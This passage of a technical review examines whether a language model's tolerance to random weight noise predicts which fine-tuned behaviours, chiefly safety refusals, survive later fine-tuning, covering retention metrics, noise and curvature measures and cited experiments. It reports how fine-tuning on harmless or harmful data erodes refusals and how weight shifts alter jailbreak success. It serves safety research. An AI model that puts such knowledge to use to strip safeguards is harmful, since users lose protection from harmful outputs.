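# Does robustness to weight perturbation predict which fine-tuned behaviours survive later updates?

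## What it means for a behaviour to survive an update

Robustness to weight perturbation is the degree to which a trained AI model keeps behaving as before when someone makes small changes to its weights, the numbers inside it. Developers usually retrain a language model later, for a new purpose or on new data, and it loses some of what it had learned. If a test that takes little compute could identify beforehand which behaviours will last, developers would have much less to check after retraining. Some researchers have proposed using robustness to small weight changes as such a test.

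### Weights, training and updates

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Its weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the function does. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions match the text it should have produced.

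Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. The developer trains the model on a huge general collection of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, usually instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on the comparisons without using a scoring model. When training every weight would be too expensive, developers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original weights and train pairs of small extra matrices, whose products they add to the originals. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper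 to run. It doesn't require training.

An update is any later change to the weights of a model that already has the behaviour of interest. Most updates are further fine-tuning, which is common because pretraining a new model has become so expensive, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). Updates are also frequent, and *LoRASuite* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by how soon adapters trained on one version of a model become obsolete when the next version arrives.

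The damage varies widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses when they trained seven released models further on legal and medical data, and the losses depended on the method. In a controlled comparison, losses averaged 12.66% with supervised fine-tuning and less than 3% with direct preference optimisation.

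### The order of events

To test whether a behaviour survives an update, researchers start with a pretrained model. They add a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, answering briefly or solving a kind of problem, and measure it. Then they update the model for some other purpose and measure the behaviour again. The purpose must be different because losing the behaviour is the intended result of an update designed to remove it.

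In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, trained them on writing about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. They measured the loss on held-out music text right after the music training and again after the chemistry fine-tuning. Models with nearly equal losses after the music training had different losses after the chemistry fine-tuning, because some models' pretraining data had included the music text.

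So a good score at handover does not show that a behaviour is durable, and this is true of refusal too. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven released models on small sets of harmless instructions, and by the largest set six of them had stopped refusing harmful requests entirely. Some of those six had refused almost every harmful request at the start, so they would have passed an ordinary refusal test run before the update.

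### Retention as a fraction

Retention is how much of a behaviour remains after an update. As a fraction, it compares what is left with what the training had put there:

retention = (score after the update − score before the behaviour was trained) ÷ (score after that training − score before it)

Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful requests before safety training, 90% after it, and 50% after a later update. The training added 80 percentage points and 40 of them remain, so retention is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. Dividing 50 by 90 would give 0.56, but that includes refusals the model already produced before the training. A retention of 1 means that the update removed none of the gain, and 0 means that the behaviour returned to its level before safety training. Retention can exceed 1 if an update strengthens the behaviour, or be negative if the update pushes it below its starting level.

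The fraction is unreliable when the training had little effect. If refusal rose only from 85% to 90%, a change of two prompts in a hundred moves retention by 0.4. The fraction also needs a sensible floor. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) compares damaged models with intact ones using a formula of the same form, but its floor is the score from guessing rather than the score before training. On a test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, a fall from 85% to 55% leaves half of the ability, although the raw score drops by only about a third. The choice of floor can decide which behaviour looks fragile. When Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility, either correcting for chance or comparing only tasks with the same answer format, nine of the reported differences shrank, vanished or reversed.

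An average shows only the net change. If a model refused 90 of 100 test prompts before an update and 50 after it, it may have stopped refusing 40 and changed nothing else, or it may have stopped refusing 50 and started refusing the 10 it used to answer. For this reason, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) proposes counting, item by item, the answers that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

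Low retention also does not show that the model has lost the underlying ability. In the experiments of *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning quickly suppressed the old behaviour in the model's output, while the internal representations that supported it eroded much more slowly. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the time to lose the representations was inversely proportional to the square of that rate. With steps a tenth as large, suppression would take about ten times as long and the loss of the representations about a hundred times as long. Retention as defined above measures only output, which is usually what a user or an assessor cares about, but a behaviour with zero retention may be easy to bring back.

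Retention also depends partly on the random seed, so a single training run gives at best a rough estimate of it. When Lee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the one model that had kept some of its refusals, changing only the seed, the share of harmful requests it complied with ranged from 48% to 80%.

### The idea under test

A weight perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a model's weights, made to test its effect on behaviour. Usually the researcher adds a small random number to every weight, tests the model, and repeats with larger numbers. A behaviour's noise tolerance, which can be measured in several ways, is the size of random perturbation it withstands before it degrades by a stated amount. The hypothesis is that a behaviour that withstands small random changes will also withstand the changes from later training.

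Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that fine-tuning can be treated as a small perturbation because it usually leaves the weights close to where they began. A model that is insensitive to small perturbations in general should therefore be insensitive to fine-tuning. Random noise is an attractive test because it favours no particular task, and nobody knows at the time of the test what the later training will be.

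The hypothesis is weakest in assuming that robustness to random noise is general. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new data, and the old behaviour may be unusually fragile or unusually robust in that direction. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which used both noise and fine-tuning, acknowledges that fine-tuning may make more structured changes than noise does. The hypothesis requires average robustness over random directions to help predict robustness in the direction the update takes, and only experiments can show how often it does.

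### Across models, across recipes, within one model

"Noise tolerance predicts retention" can mean any of the following, depending on what one is ranking.

| What the test ranks | What stays the same | What a good ranking would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, by how well each keeps one behaviour | The behaviour and the kind of update | Which model to build on |
| Training recipes for one model design | The design and the kind of update | How to train the next model |
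| Different behaviours inside one model | The model and the update | Which behaviours to re-test first |

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared four released chat models. They scored each by how well it kept refusing harmful requests as random changes to its weights grew. Each model was in what they call a "safety basin", a region of weights within which refusal hardly changed and outside which it dropped sharply. They reported that models with higher scores behaved more safely after fine-tuning.

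Two studies compared pretraining recipes. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of the same design on increasing amounts of text. Longer pretraining increased the harm done by a fixed amount of noise and by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Watts and colleagues changed the pretraining method to make models less sensitive to weight changes and found less forgetting. Both studies mainly measured harm to abilities from pretraining rather than the loss of a behaviour added later.

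Asking which fine-tuned behaviours will survive mainly means asking how to rank the behaviours within one model. An update can affect some of them much more than others. Thede and colleagues found that an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, after training on legal data, scored 0.4% higher than before on a test of general knowledge and 16.4% lower on robustness across languages. To be useful here, robustness to weight perturbation would have had to predict that difference from the weights before that training.

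Noise tolerance can rank models correctly and still rank behaviours wrongly. Suppose models A and B both refuse harmful requests and answer briefly. In each model, brevity withstands more noise than refusal does, and A withstands more noise than B on both behaviours. Someone then trains both models on long legal memoranda. The memoranda have nothing to do with harmful requests, so most refusals survive, but they push directly against brevity, so both models lose most of it. A keeps more of each behaviour than B. Noise tolerance therefore ranked the models correctly for each behaviour but ranked the behaviours wrongly within each model. The update affected brevity much more than refusal, and a noise test done without the update cannot measure that difference.

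Wang and Bagci ran the closest existing test of the ranking inside one model, using compression rather than fine-tuning. They damaged eight models at random in four ways, including adding noise and deleting layers, and recorded the order in which 16 tasks failed in each of four answer formats. They then compressed the models by quantisation and by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The order under random damage predicted the order under compression, with a median correlation of 0.81. This supports the idea that fragility belongs to the behaviour as much as to the damage. But compression methods are designed to preserve a model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them, so the result may not carry over. It also held only for short answers. On longer tasks, such as writing code or reasoning in steps, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order.

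### What would count as prediction

To count as a predictor, a noise test must use only the model from before the update. Such a test can more easily predict the order in which behaviours will fail than how much of each will survive. Wang and Bagci predicted which tasks would fail first without any data from the compressed models, but to predict how much accuracy each task would keep, they had to measure the overall strength of the damage on four tasks after compression. The order may be enough for an assessor who only wants to know which behaviours to check first.

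The test also has to work on updates that were not used to choose it. A researcher who tries enough sizes and forms of noise will find one that fits any handful of past updates. A similar problem has arisen in an older debate over whether flat models generalise better, meaning that they do better on data they did not train on. A model is flat if its loss rises slowly as the weights move away from their trained values. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) cites a large study in which measures of flatness tracked generalisation more closely than the alternatives did. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, 2021) then showed that switching to certain common training algorithms could break the link. Rescaling the weights could also change many of the measures without changing the model's outputs. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) recounts that one later measure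 showed little or no correlation with generalisation when other researchers tried it on larger models and datasets. Noise tolerance is closely related to flatness and should be held to the same standard.

Finally, the test has to beat simpler predictors, such as the behaviour's score before the update or the kind of behaviour it is. The compression results give mixed evidence that it can. Random damage predicted which individual facts a compressed model would lose (correlations of 0.58 to 0.71) far better than the answer's frequency in training text did (0.23 to 0.37). Wang and Bagci predicted the accuracy left in each task with a typical error of 0.11 to 0.12 using a model's own damage profile, compared with 0.20 to 0.21 when they assumed that every task declines equally. But profiles borrowed from other families of models did almost as well, at 0.12 to 0.13, so most of the information lay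 in the task and the answer format, and testing the particular model added little. If fine-tuned behaviours follow the same pattern, a published table of fragile and robust behaviours would serve nearly as well as a noise test on each new model.

All of this requires a fair number of cases. Lee and colleagues computed a fragility score from models' internal activity before any fine-tuning, without using noise. Among the five models that were safe at the outset, the one with the lowest score kept the most refusals, but a random score would have picked out that model a fifth of the time. They describe the result as an association and do not claim that it is a calibrated forecast.

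## How robustness to weight perturbation is measured

Measuring a behaviour's robustness to weight perturbation requires choosing how to distribute the perturbation across the weights, how large to make it, how to score the behaviour and how many random perturbations to try. Published tests differ on all four, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite rankings of the same behaviours.

### Equal noise on every weight

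The simplest test is to add to each weight a random number drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, did this to Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests, marking each answer as a pass or a fail. The coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and 0 at 0.006. The noise tolerance of coding therefore depends on how much loss is allowed. It is about σ = 0.003 for a loss of a tenth of the score and about 0.005 for a loss of half.

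These values are small, but the changes add up over billions of weights. The length of the whole shift (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is about σ√d for a model with d weights. With 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003, that is about 251. Researchers use this length to compare noise with the distance an update moves the weights.

Chen and colleagues say that a model has a σ-basin for a behaviour if

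S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ

Here θ stands for the weights, ε for noise of standard deviation σ, S for the score (from 0 to 1), E for the average over random draws, and τ for the allowed loss in score. If a model always refuses harmful requests without noise and refuses 95% of them on average with noise, it has a σ-basin at that noise level for any τ of 0.05 or more. The average doesn't show whether every draw removes 5% of the refusals or one draw in twenty removes all of them. A stricter version of the definition uses the share of random directions that leave the score exactly unchanged.

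To estimate that share, Chen and colleagues sampled random directions and counted how many left the score unchanged. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, converts that count into a lower limit on the share among all possible directions. From 100,000 samples they concluded, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score unchanged at σ = 0.01, and over 65% at σ = 0.02. Such a claim does not need so many samples, since by the same formula, 51 directions would support the 90% figure if all of them left the score unchanged.

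The noise levels in this result are doubtful because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In its table of raw scores, refusal is unchanged only up to 0.001, while its description of the test gives a maximum noise level of 0.003. For a related result, σ is 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. Several of these mismatches are by a factor of ten, so a misplaced decimal point may explain them, but the paper doesn't address this. The finding that most random directions are harmless up to some size is more reliable than the size itself. This finding also doesn't mean that refusal has a 90% chance of surviving an update, since training doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

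### Noise scaled to the model

The same amount of noise changes a small weight proportionally much more than a large one, so some researchers adjust the noise to the part of the model they add it to.

Springer and colleagues scaled the noise to the spread of the random weights a network starts training with, which can differ from layer to layer. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance γ²Σ, where Σ is the covariance of those starting weights and γ sets the strength. With γ = 0.1, the noise added to each weight has a tenth of the spread used to initialise it. They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word or part of a word, so lower is better. Using the rise rather than the final value matters because the models they compared had different perplexities before the noise was added.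 They preferred perplexity to accuracy because it is smoother and less noisy, and often a better guide to the quality of small models.

This scaling takes no account of how much the weights have grown or shrunk during training. Peng and colleagues used the trained weights instead. For each layer i they drew a random direction dᵢ and gave it the same length as the layer's own weights θᵢ:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ ÷ ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

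The double bars denote length, or norm. They then added α times this direction to the weights, so α = 0.1 shifts every layer by 10% of its norm. Their VISAGE score summarises how safe the model remains along the way:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to S(α) < S_max

In this formula, S is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, and S_max is 100, so a higher VISAGE score is better. The range ends at half the layer norm because the models were completely broken beyond it. At each of 20 steps along a direction, the researchers gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for typical refusal phrases. They tried eight random directions on Llama 2, then used three from then on because the average of three was close to the average of all eight.

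Read literally, the condition at the end of the formula excludes every point at which the model refuses nothing. Suppose that one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 in either direction and nothing beyond, and that another does the same up to α = 0.3. Both score 100, but without the condition they would score 20 and 60. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as the average depth of the basin and leave a measure of its width to future work. However, the width limits how far an update can move the weights before refusal fails.

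VISAGE scores also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. One Mistral model scored 74.11 with its default system prompt and 20.78 with none. The paper also gives two scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, 73.26 and 77.37, without explaining the difference. Searching for refusal phrases causes errors too. At α = 0.5, Llama 2 produced strings of unconnected words, which count as a successful attack because they contain no refusal. In a separate check, its text stayed fluent up to about α = 0.4, so this problem affects only the edges of the range.

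### Average and worst-case curvature

Curvature describes what happens when the shifts are very small. The gradient g lists how steeply the loss L changes as each weight moves. The Hessian H is a table with a row and a column for every weight, and it records how the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. For a small shift δ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The middle term averages to zero over random noise because a shift is as likely to go downhill as uphill, so only the last term remains. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and researchers usually reduce them to a single number in one of two ways.

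- The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Equal noise of standard deviation σ raises the loss by ½σ² times the trace, on average.
- The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, the most harmful shift of length r raises the loss by ½r²λmax.

Average damage from random noise and damage from the worst-case shift can give very different pictures of robustness. For example, two models might have a million weights each. Model A has a curvature of 0.002 in every direction, while model B has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and about 0.001 in all the others. Both traces are about 2,000, so random noise does the same average damage to both. Yet the most harmful shift of a given length does 500,000 times as much damage to B as to A. Estimating the average also takes more random draws for B, because half of its average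 damage comes from a single direction and individual draws typically miss the average by about 70%. In A, every draw gives nearly the same result.

A worst-case test can also use shifts too large for the approximation above. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, define sharpness within a radius ε as the largest value of

(L(θ′) − L(θ)) ÷ (1 + L(θ))

for any weights θ′ within a distance ε of θ. Nobody can try every direction, so researchers search for a bad one by following the gradient uphill, and the true worst case may be worse than the one they find. Chen and colleagues ran such a search with shifts of the same length as their random noise. Even the smallest shift they tried wiped out every ability they tested.

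Researchers use "sharpness" for several of these quantities. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) warns of this and uses the word for the largest eigenvalue, either of H itself or of a "preconditioned" version that accounts for the different step sizes the training algorithm gives to different weights. A finding that sharper models forget more is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity the researchers measured.

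The largest eigenvalue is also hard to compute for a large model. The usual methods can need hundreds of repeated calculations, and the fast software that language models run on often cannot compute second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) report in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that most existing studies have therefore used models with only about 10 million weights.

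Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, returned to noise as a substitute for computing λmax. They added very small noise (σ = 0.00001) to the weights and measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They averaged over ten draws of noise for each batch of text. For a model with 14 million weights, small enough to compute λmax directly, the estimate followed λmax closely throughout pretraining. This supports using the estimate to compare successive stages of one model. It does not show that the two would agree elsewhere, because an average over random noise reflects all the eigenvalues, not just the largest. For example, the estimate would be about the same for models A and B.

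### Curvature along the update

An update δ moves the weights in one direction, so the curvature that matters most for a behaviour is the curvature of its own loss in that direction. This directional curvature is δᵀHδ ÷ ‖δ‖², where H is the Hessian of that loss. It can lie anywhere between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H, so neither the trace nor λmax determines it.

Kalra and colleagues work with a closely related quantity, directional sharpness:

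λ_dir = ΔᵀHΔ ÷ Δᵀg

Here Δ is the direction of a training step and g is the gradient of the loss. As the step size along Δ grows, the loss first falls and then rises. To second order, it returns to its starting level when the step size reaches 2 ÷ λ_dir, so curvature can be measured without the Hessian. To find this step size, one doubles or halves a trial value until the crossing point lies between two values, then narrows the gap by bisection. Dividing 2 by the resulting step size gives a measure called critical sharpness. The search usually takes five or six runs of the model over the data, and it has been used on models with up to 7 billion weights.

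They also measure one loss along the update direction for another, such as the loss on pretraining text along the direction that improves mathematics. A researcher could replace the pretraining text with examples of refusal to measure how sharply the loss on refusal curves along a planned update. This requires the new training data, or something like it, to compute the direction. A developer who is about to fine-tune a model has that data and could compute a trial step with little compute, but an assessor who has to judge the model before anyone has chosen the update could not. One trial step may also be a poor guide to a long training run, which can change direction many times.

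### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues objected that most measures of sharpness can change while the model stays the same. Their proof concerns networks built from rectifiers, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, trained so that their product is 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)². With a = b = 1, the loss is zero and the trace of the Hessian, a² + b², is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the loss is still zero, but the trace is 100.01. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, equals the trace in both cases because the other eigenvalue is zero. Adding small random noise of the same scale to both weights now raises the loss about 50 times as much on average, although the model computes the same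 thing. Dinh and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling can make λmax arbitrarily large. They also showed that, for a simple rectifier network, the region around every minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat by that measure.

The usual reply is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. If noise changes a and b in proportion to their values, it does the same damage to both versions of the small model. Peng and colleagues' layer scaling works this way. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure of flatness that does not change when the layers are rescaled. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a network in the middle of training, its measured sharpness jumped, but further training soon brought it down again. Ordinary training therefore seems unlikely to leave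 a model with such unevenly scaled layers. The objection is strongest for comparisons between models with different designs or training histories.

The scaling of the noise still matters when comparing two behaviours in one model under the same noise in the same weights, if the behaviours depend on different layers. Suppose brevity depends only on a layer whose weights are typically about 0.1 in size, and refusal only on a layer whose weights are typically about 0.01.

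| Behaviour | Typical weight in its layer | Noise at which it fails | The same noise as a share of the typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.1 | 0.010 | 10% |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.004 | 40% |

Which behaviour fails first in the same model depends on how the noise is scaled. When both layers receive equal noise, refusal fails first, at a spread of 0.004. When the noise is scaled to each layer's norm, brevity fails first, at 10% of the norm. The noise can also be scaled to the spread of each layer's weights at initialisation. If that spread was 0.02 for both layers, refusal fails at γ = 0.2 and brevity at γ = 0.5, which is the same order as with equal noise.

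Which order is more useful depends on the update. Adam, the training algorithm used for much fine-tuning, adjusts the step for each weight, which tends to move large and small weights by similar amounts. In that respect, an Adam update resembles equal noise more than layer-scaled noise. Low-rank adapters change only the matrices they are attached to, so adding noise to the rest of the model tests for damage that the update cannot cause.

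### Pass-or-fail scores and ceilings

Whether a behaviour seems to sit in a basin depends partly on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues found flat basins with steep edges when they marked each answer as pass or fail. When they scored the same Qwen model by the likelihood it gave to the answers, the curve was smooth and had no flat floor.

A pass-or-fail score can stay flat while noise in the weights does most of its damage. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 90% and always writes down its most probable answer. Noise lowers the right answer's probability to 55%. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.60, but the model still passes. Slightly more noise lowers the probability to 45% and raises a wrong answer to 50%, so the model fails.

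Chen and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation. They asked noisy copies of the model to plan the hacking of a government database, with each copy always choosing its most probable next word. The noise changed many of the words in the responses, but every copy still refused. They tested only one request on nine copies, however, and a refusal can vary more than a program or a calculation and still be acceptable.

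A pass-or-fail score is the right way to find the noise level at which users would notice a failure, but likelihood is more informative for distinguishing between two behaviours that both still pass.

A related problem is that a behaviour that starts near the maximum score can lose robustness with little change in its score. Suppose each test prompt has a margin, the amount of damage the model can take before it fails on that prompt. Margins for refusal are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and those for brevity have mean 1 and the same standard deviation. If noise reduces every margin by 2, the refusal score falls from almost 100% to 98%, while the brevity score falls from 84% to 16%, even though both behaviours have lost the same amount of margin. Refusal is more robust in the sense that it started with larger margins. But if a second round of damage reduces them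 by another 2, its score falls from 98% to 50%, which we could not have predicted from the first result alone.

Refusal tests often leave almost no room to see differences between models. The four chat models that Peng and colleagues tested failed to refuse only 0.19% to 2.5% of 520 harmful requests before any noise was added. Harder prompts can reveal a change sooner. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and found that small shifts in the weights strongly affected whether the jailbreaks worked. Some of the shifted models resisted them better than the original did. But the jailbreaks came from a collection of prompts that had already succeeded against these models, so a random change was more likely to make them fail than to help them. The Llama 2 test also used only six jailbreaks, four of which worked on the unshifted model. A fairer test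 would use prompts of varying difficulty, chosen without first checking which ones the model fails.

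## Theory: when a flat loss implies retention and when it does not

An update does more damage to a behaviour the further it moves the weights and the more sharply the behaviour's loss curves in the direction of movement. A noise test measures the average curvature over all directions. The curvature in the update's direction can be thousands of times larger than this average, so a behaviour can withstand a lot of noise and still disappear after a short fine-tuning run.

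### The quadratic approximation

Let L be the loss on examples of one behaviour, such as refusals, and let δ be the update. For a small update, the change in L is roughly a slope term, gᵀδ, plus a curvature term, ½δᵀHδ. If training has brought the model close to a minimum of L, the gradient g is nearly zero and the slope term drops out. Watts and colleagues write what remains as

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ × ‖δ‖² × κ(δ)

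where κ(δ) is the directional curvature along the update. An update twice as long in the same direction does four times the damage.

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this approximation to explain why networks forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. The curvature of the old task's loss determines how much a given change in the weights raises that loss. How far the weights move depends partly on the curvature of the new task's loss, so testing the old behaviour under weight noise cannot measure that distance.

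The damage from a small update of length r is at most about ½r²λmax, so a low λmax implies retention whatever the update's direction. Even when λmax is high, an update may do little damage if it moves the weights mostly along directions of low curvature. *PLATE* (2026) tightens the bound for methods that can only move the weights in certain directions, such as low-rank adapters, by replacing λmax with the largest curvature among those directions.

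*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied the same limit to language models and computed the largest eigenvalue after different kinds of safety and capability training. It suggests that curvature could explain why models forgot safety training more than capability training. Models also forgot less of SaferDialogues, a safety dataset that left lower curvature than the others. This is some support for ranking behaviours by their worst-case curvature, which random noise doesn't measure.

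Damage from successive updates does not simply add up. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) extends the formula to a series of updates, and for two of them the total is

½δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + ½δ₂ᵀHδ₂ + δ₁ᵀHδ₂

Two identical updates together do four times the damage of one, so the second adds three times as much as the first. An update that is the exact opposite of the first undoes it. Even if one update did little harm, a similar one may therefore do more.

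### Where the approximation can fail

The approximation assumes that the gradient is small, that the step is small and that the loss is a good stand-in for the behaviour.

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested the first of these on small image classifiers. Each network learned to tell two classes apart, such as the digits 0 and 1, and then learned a second pair. When the networks had learned the old task well, its gradient was only 2% to 7% as large as the new task's. In the runs where forgetting was slow, the slope term made up 25% to 35% of the combined size of the two terms after 20 training steps. In a network that had learned the old task only to 78% accuracy, the old task's gradient was 94% as large as the new task's, and the slope term made up 57% of the total.

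The loss for a fine-tuned behaviour could easily still have a slope when training ends. Developers often train refusal together with other goals, and such training can stop where the gradients of the separate losses cancel, even though the refusal loss alone may still have a slope there. Adding random noise to the weights would hardly reveal that slope, but a later update can move the weights in the direction that raises the refusal loss fastest.

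The second assumption is harder to judge in advance. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* concedes that the approximation "can be arbitrarily bad" for steps of ordinary size, but defends it for the setting it studies. When Watts and colleagues checked the approximation against real fine-tuning runs, it usually overestimated the damage. Kwapong found that distance clearly mattered when the two tasks shared the same outputs, because the weights soon moved far from where the old task's curvature had been measured. A predictor built from the old task's gradient and its 20 sharpest directions then had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with forgetting on a set of photographs (1 would mean the two orderings agree completely). A simple weighted measure of the distance moved reached 0.84. Storing 100 directions instead of 20 raised the first predictor's correlation only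 to 0.49, so the problem was that the measurements were out of date.

The third assumption can fail because a loss on refusals usually averages over every word, while the first few words largely decide whether the model refuses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3.1 model on 100 harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0% to 59.6%. When they forced its answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the share fell to 2.12% without any change to the weights. Most of the damage was therefore in how the answers began, and a loss averaged over the whole text can make such damage look small.

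### Average curvature and the curvature an update meets

Suppose that all three assumptions hold. A random shift of length r spreads its squared length evenly over all n directions, on average, so the expected rise in loss is

½ × r² × (trace of H ÷ n)

The quantity in brackets is the average curvature. The curvature along an update is a weighted average, where each direction's weight is the fraction of the update's squared length that lies in that direction. These weights can be very uneven.

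Suppose a model has a million weights, and its loss on refusals has a curvature of 1,000 in ten directions and 0.001 in all the others. The trace is about 11,000 and the average curvature about 0.011. A random shift of length 0.1 adds ½ × 0.01 × 0.011, or about 0.00006, to the loss. Suppose also that a fine-tuning update of the same length has a tenth of its squared length in the ten sharp directions. The curvature along the update is about 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the update adds about 0.5 to the loss, roughly 9,000 times as much as the random shift.

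The update can do this without being aimed at refusal. It lies about 72 degrees from the sharp directions, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. If only a hundredth of its squared length lay in those directions (an angle of about 84 degrees), it would still add 0.05 to the loss. A random shift would have to be about 95 times as long as the update to add 0.5.

A noise test can also rank two behaviours in the wrong order. Suppose the same model's loss on brevity has a curvature of 0.02 in every direction.

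| Behaviour | Curvature of its loss | Rise from a random shift of length 0.1 | Rise from the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1,000 in ten directions, 0.001 elsewhere | 0.00006 | 0.5 |
| Brevity | 0.02 everywhere | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

By the noise test, refusal is the more robust of the two. The update damages it 5,000 times as much as brevity.

If the damage varied widely from one random perturbation to another, the tester would learn that refusal depends on a few sharp directions, but not whether the next update will have a large component along them.

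### Whether real updates lean towards sharp directions

Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, turned the difference between average and directional curvature into an exact formula. Zeroth-order training avoids computing the gradient. It tries small random changes to the weights, checks how the loss responds, and combines those random directions into a step. Shu and colleagues compared such a step with an ordinary gradient step, scaled so that both had the same squared length on average. With q random directions and n weights, the expected damage from the randomised step is

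½ × r² × [(1 − τ) × κ + τ × κ̄], where τ = n ÷ (n + q + 1)

Here κ is the curvature of the old loss along the gradient step and κ̄ is its average curvature. In the example above, with one random direction, τ is almost 1 and the damage falls from 0.5 to about 0.00006. With a million random directions, the damage is about 0.25. Randomising a step reduces the expected damage only if κ is greater than κ̄, and increases it if κ is less than κ̄.

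Randomly mixing the gradient can help test whether new-task gradients typically point in directions where the old losses have above-average curvature. Shu and colleagues trained a T5 language model on a series of text-classification tasks, with and without this mixing. On one order of tasks, mixing cut forgetting from 37.01 to 6.58 percentage points, while accuracy at the end of the series hardly changed (73.16% with mixing, 73.23% without). The result is consistent with new-task gradients pointing in high-curvature directions. However, mixing also reduces the average movement along the gradient, which may explain part of the reduction in forgetting.

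Kwapong's experiments give more direct support. The product of the old task's Hessian and the new task's gradient is large when the gradient points along the old task's sharp directions. Over the first 20 steps of training on the new task, its size had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with eventual forgetting in all three setups where the networks had learned the old task well. The correlation was only 0.02 in the slow-forgetting runs of the half-trained network. These networks had fewer than 300,000 weights, and forgetting in the slow runs averaged only about 1% of accuracy. Still, the successful predictor used the direction of the new training, which a noise test leaves out.

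The evidence from language models is less clear. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the harm than keeping the same number of random directions did. The whole model seems to be sensitive in these directions, so an update could damage refusal without having anything to do with safety. But the share of the updates' squared length that lay in these directions was about the same as for random directions. The test is indirect, because directions of large past change need not be directions of high curvature.

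Training on deliberately harmful data is probably an extreme case, because Chen and colleagues found that it moves the weights along nearly the worst possible directions.

### The alignment instability condition

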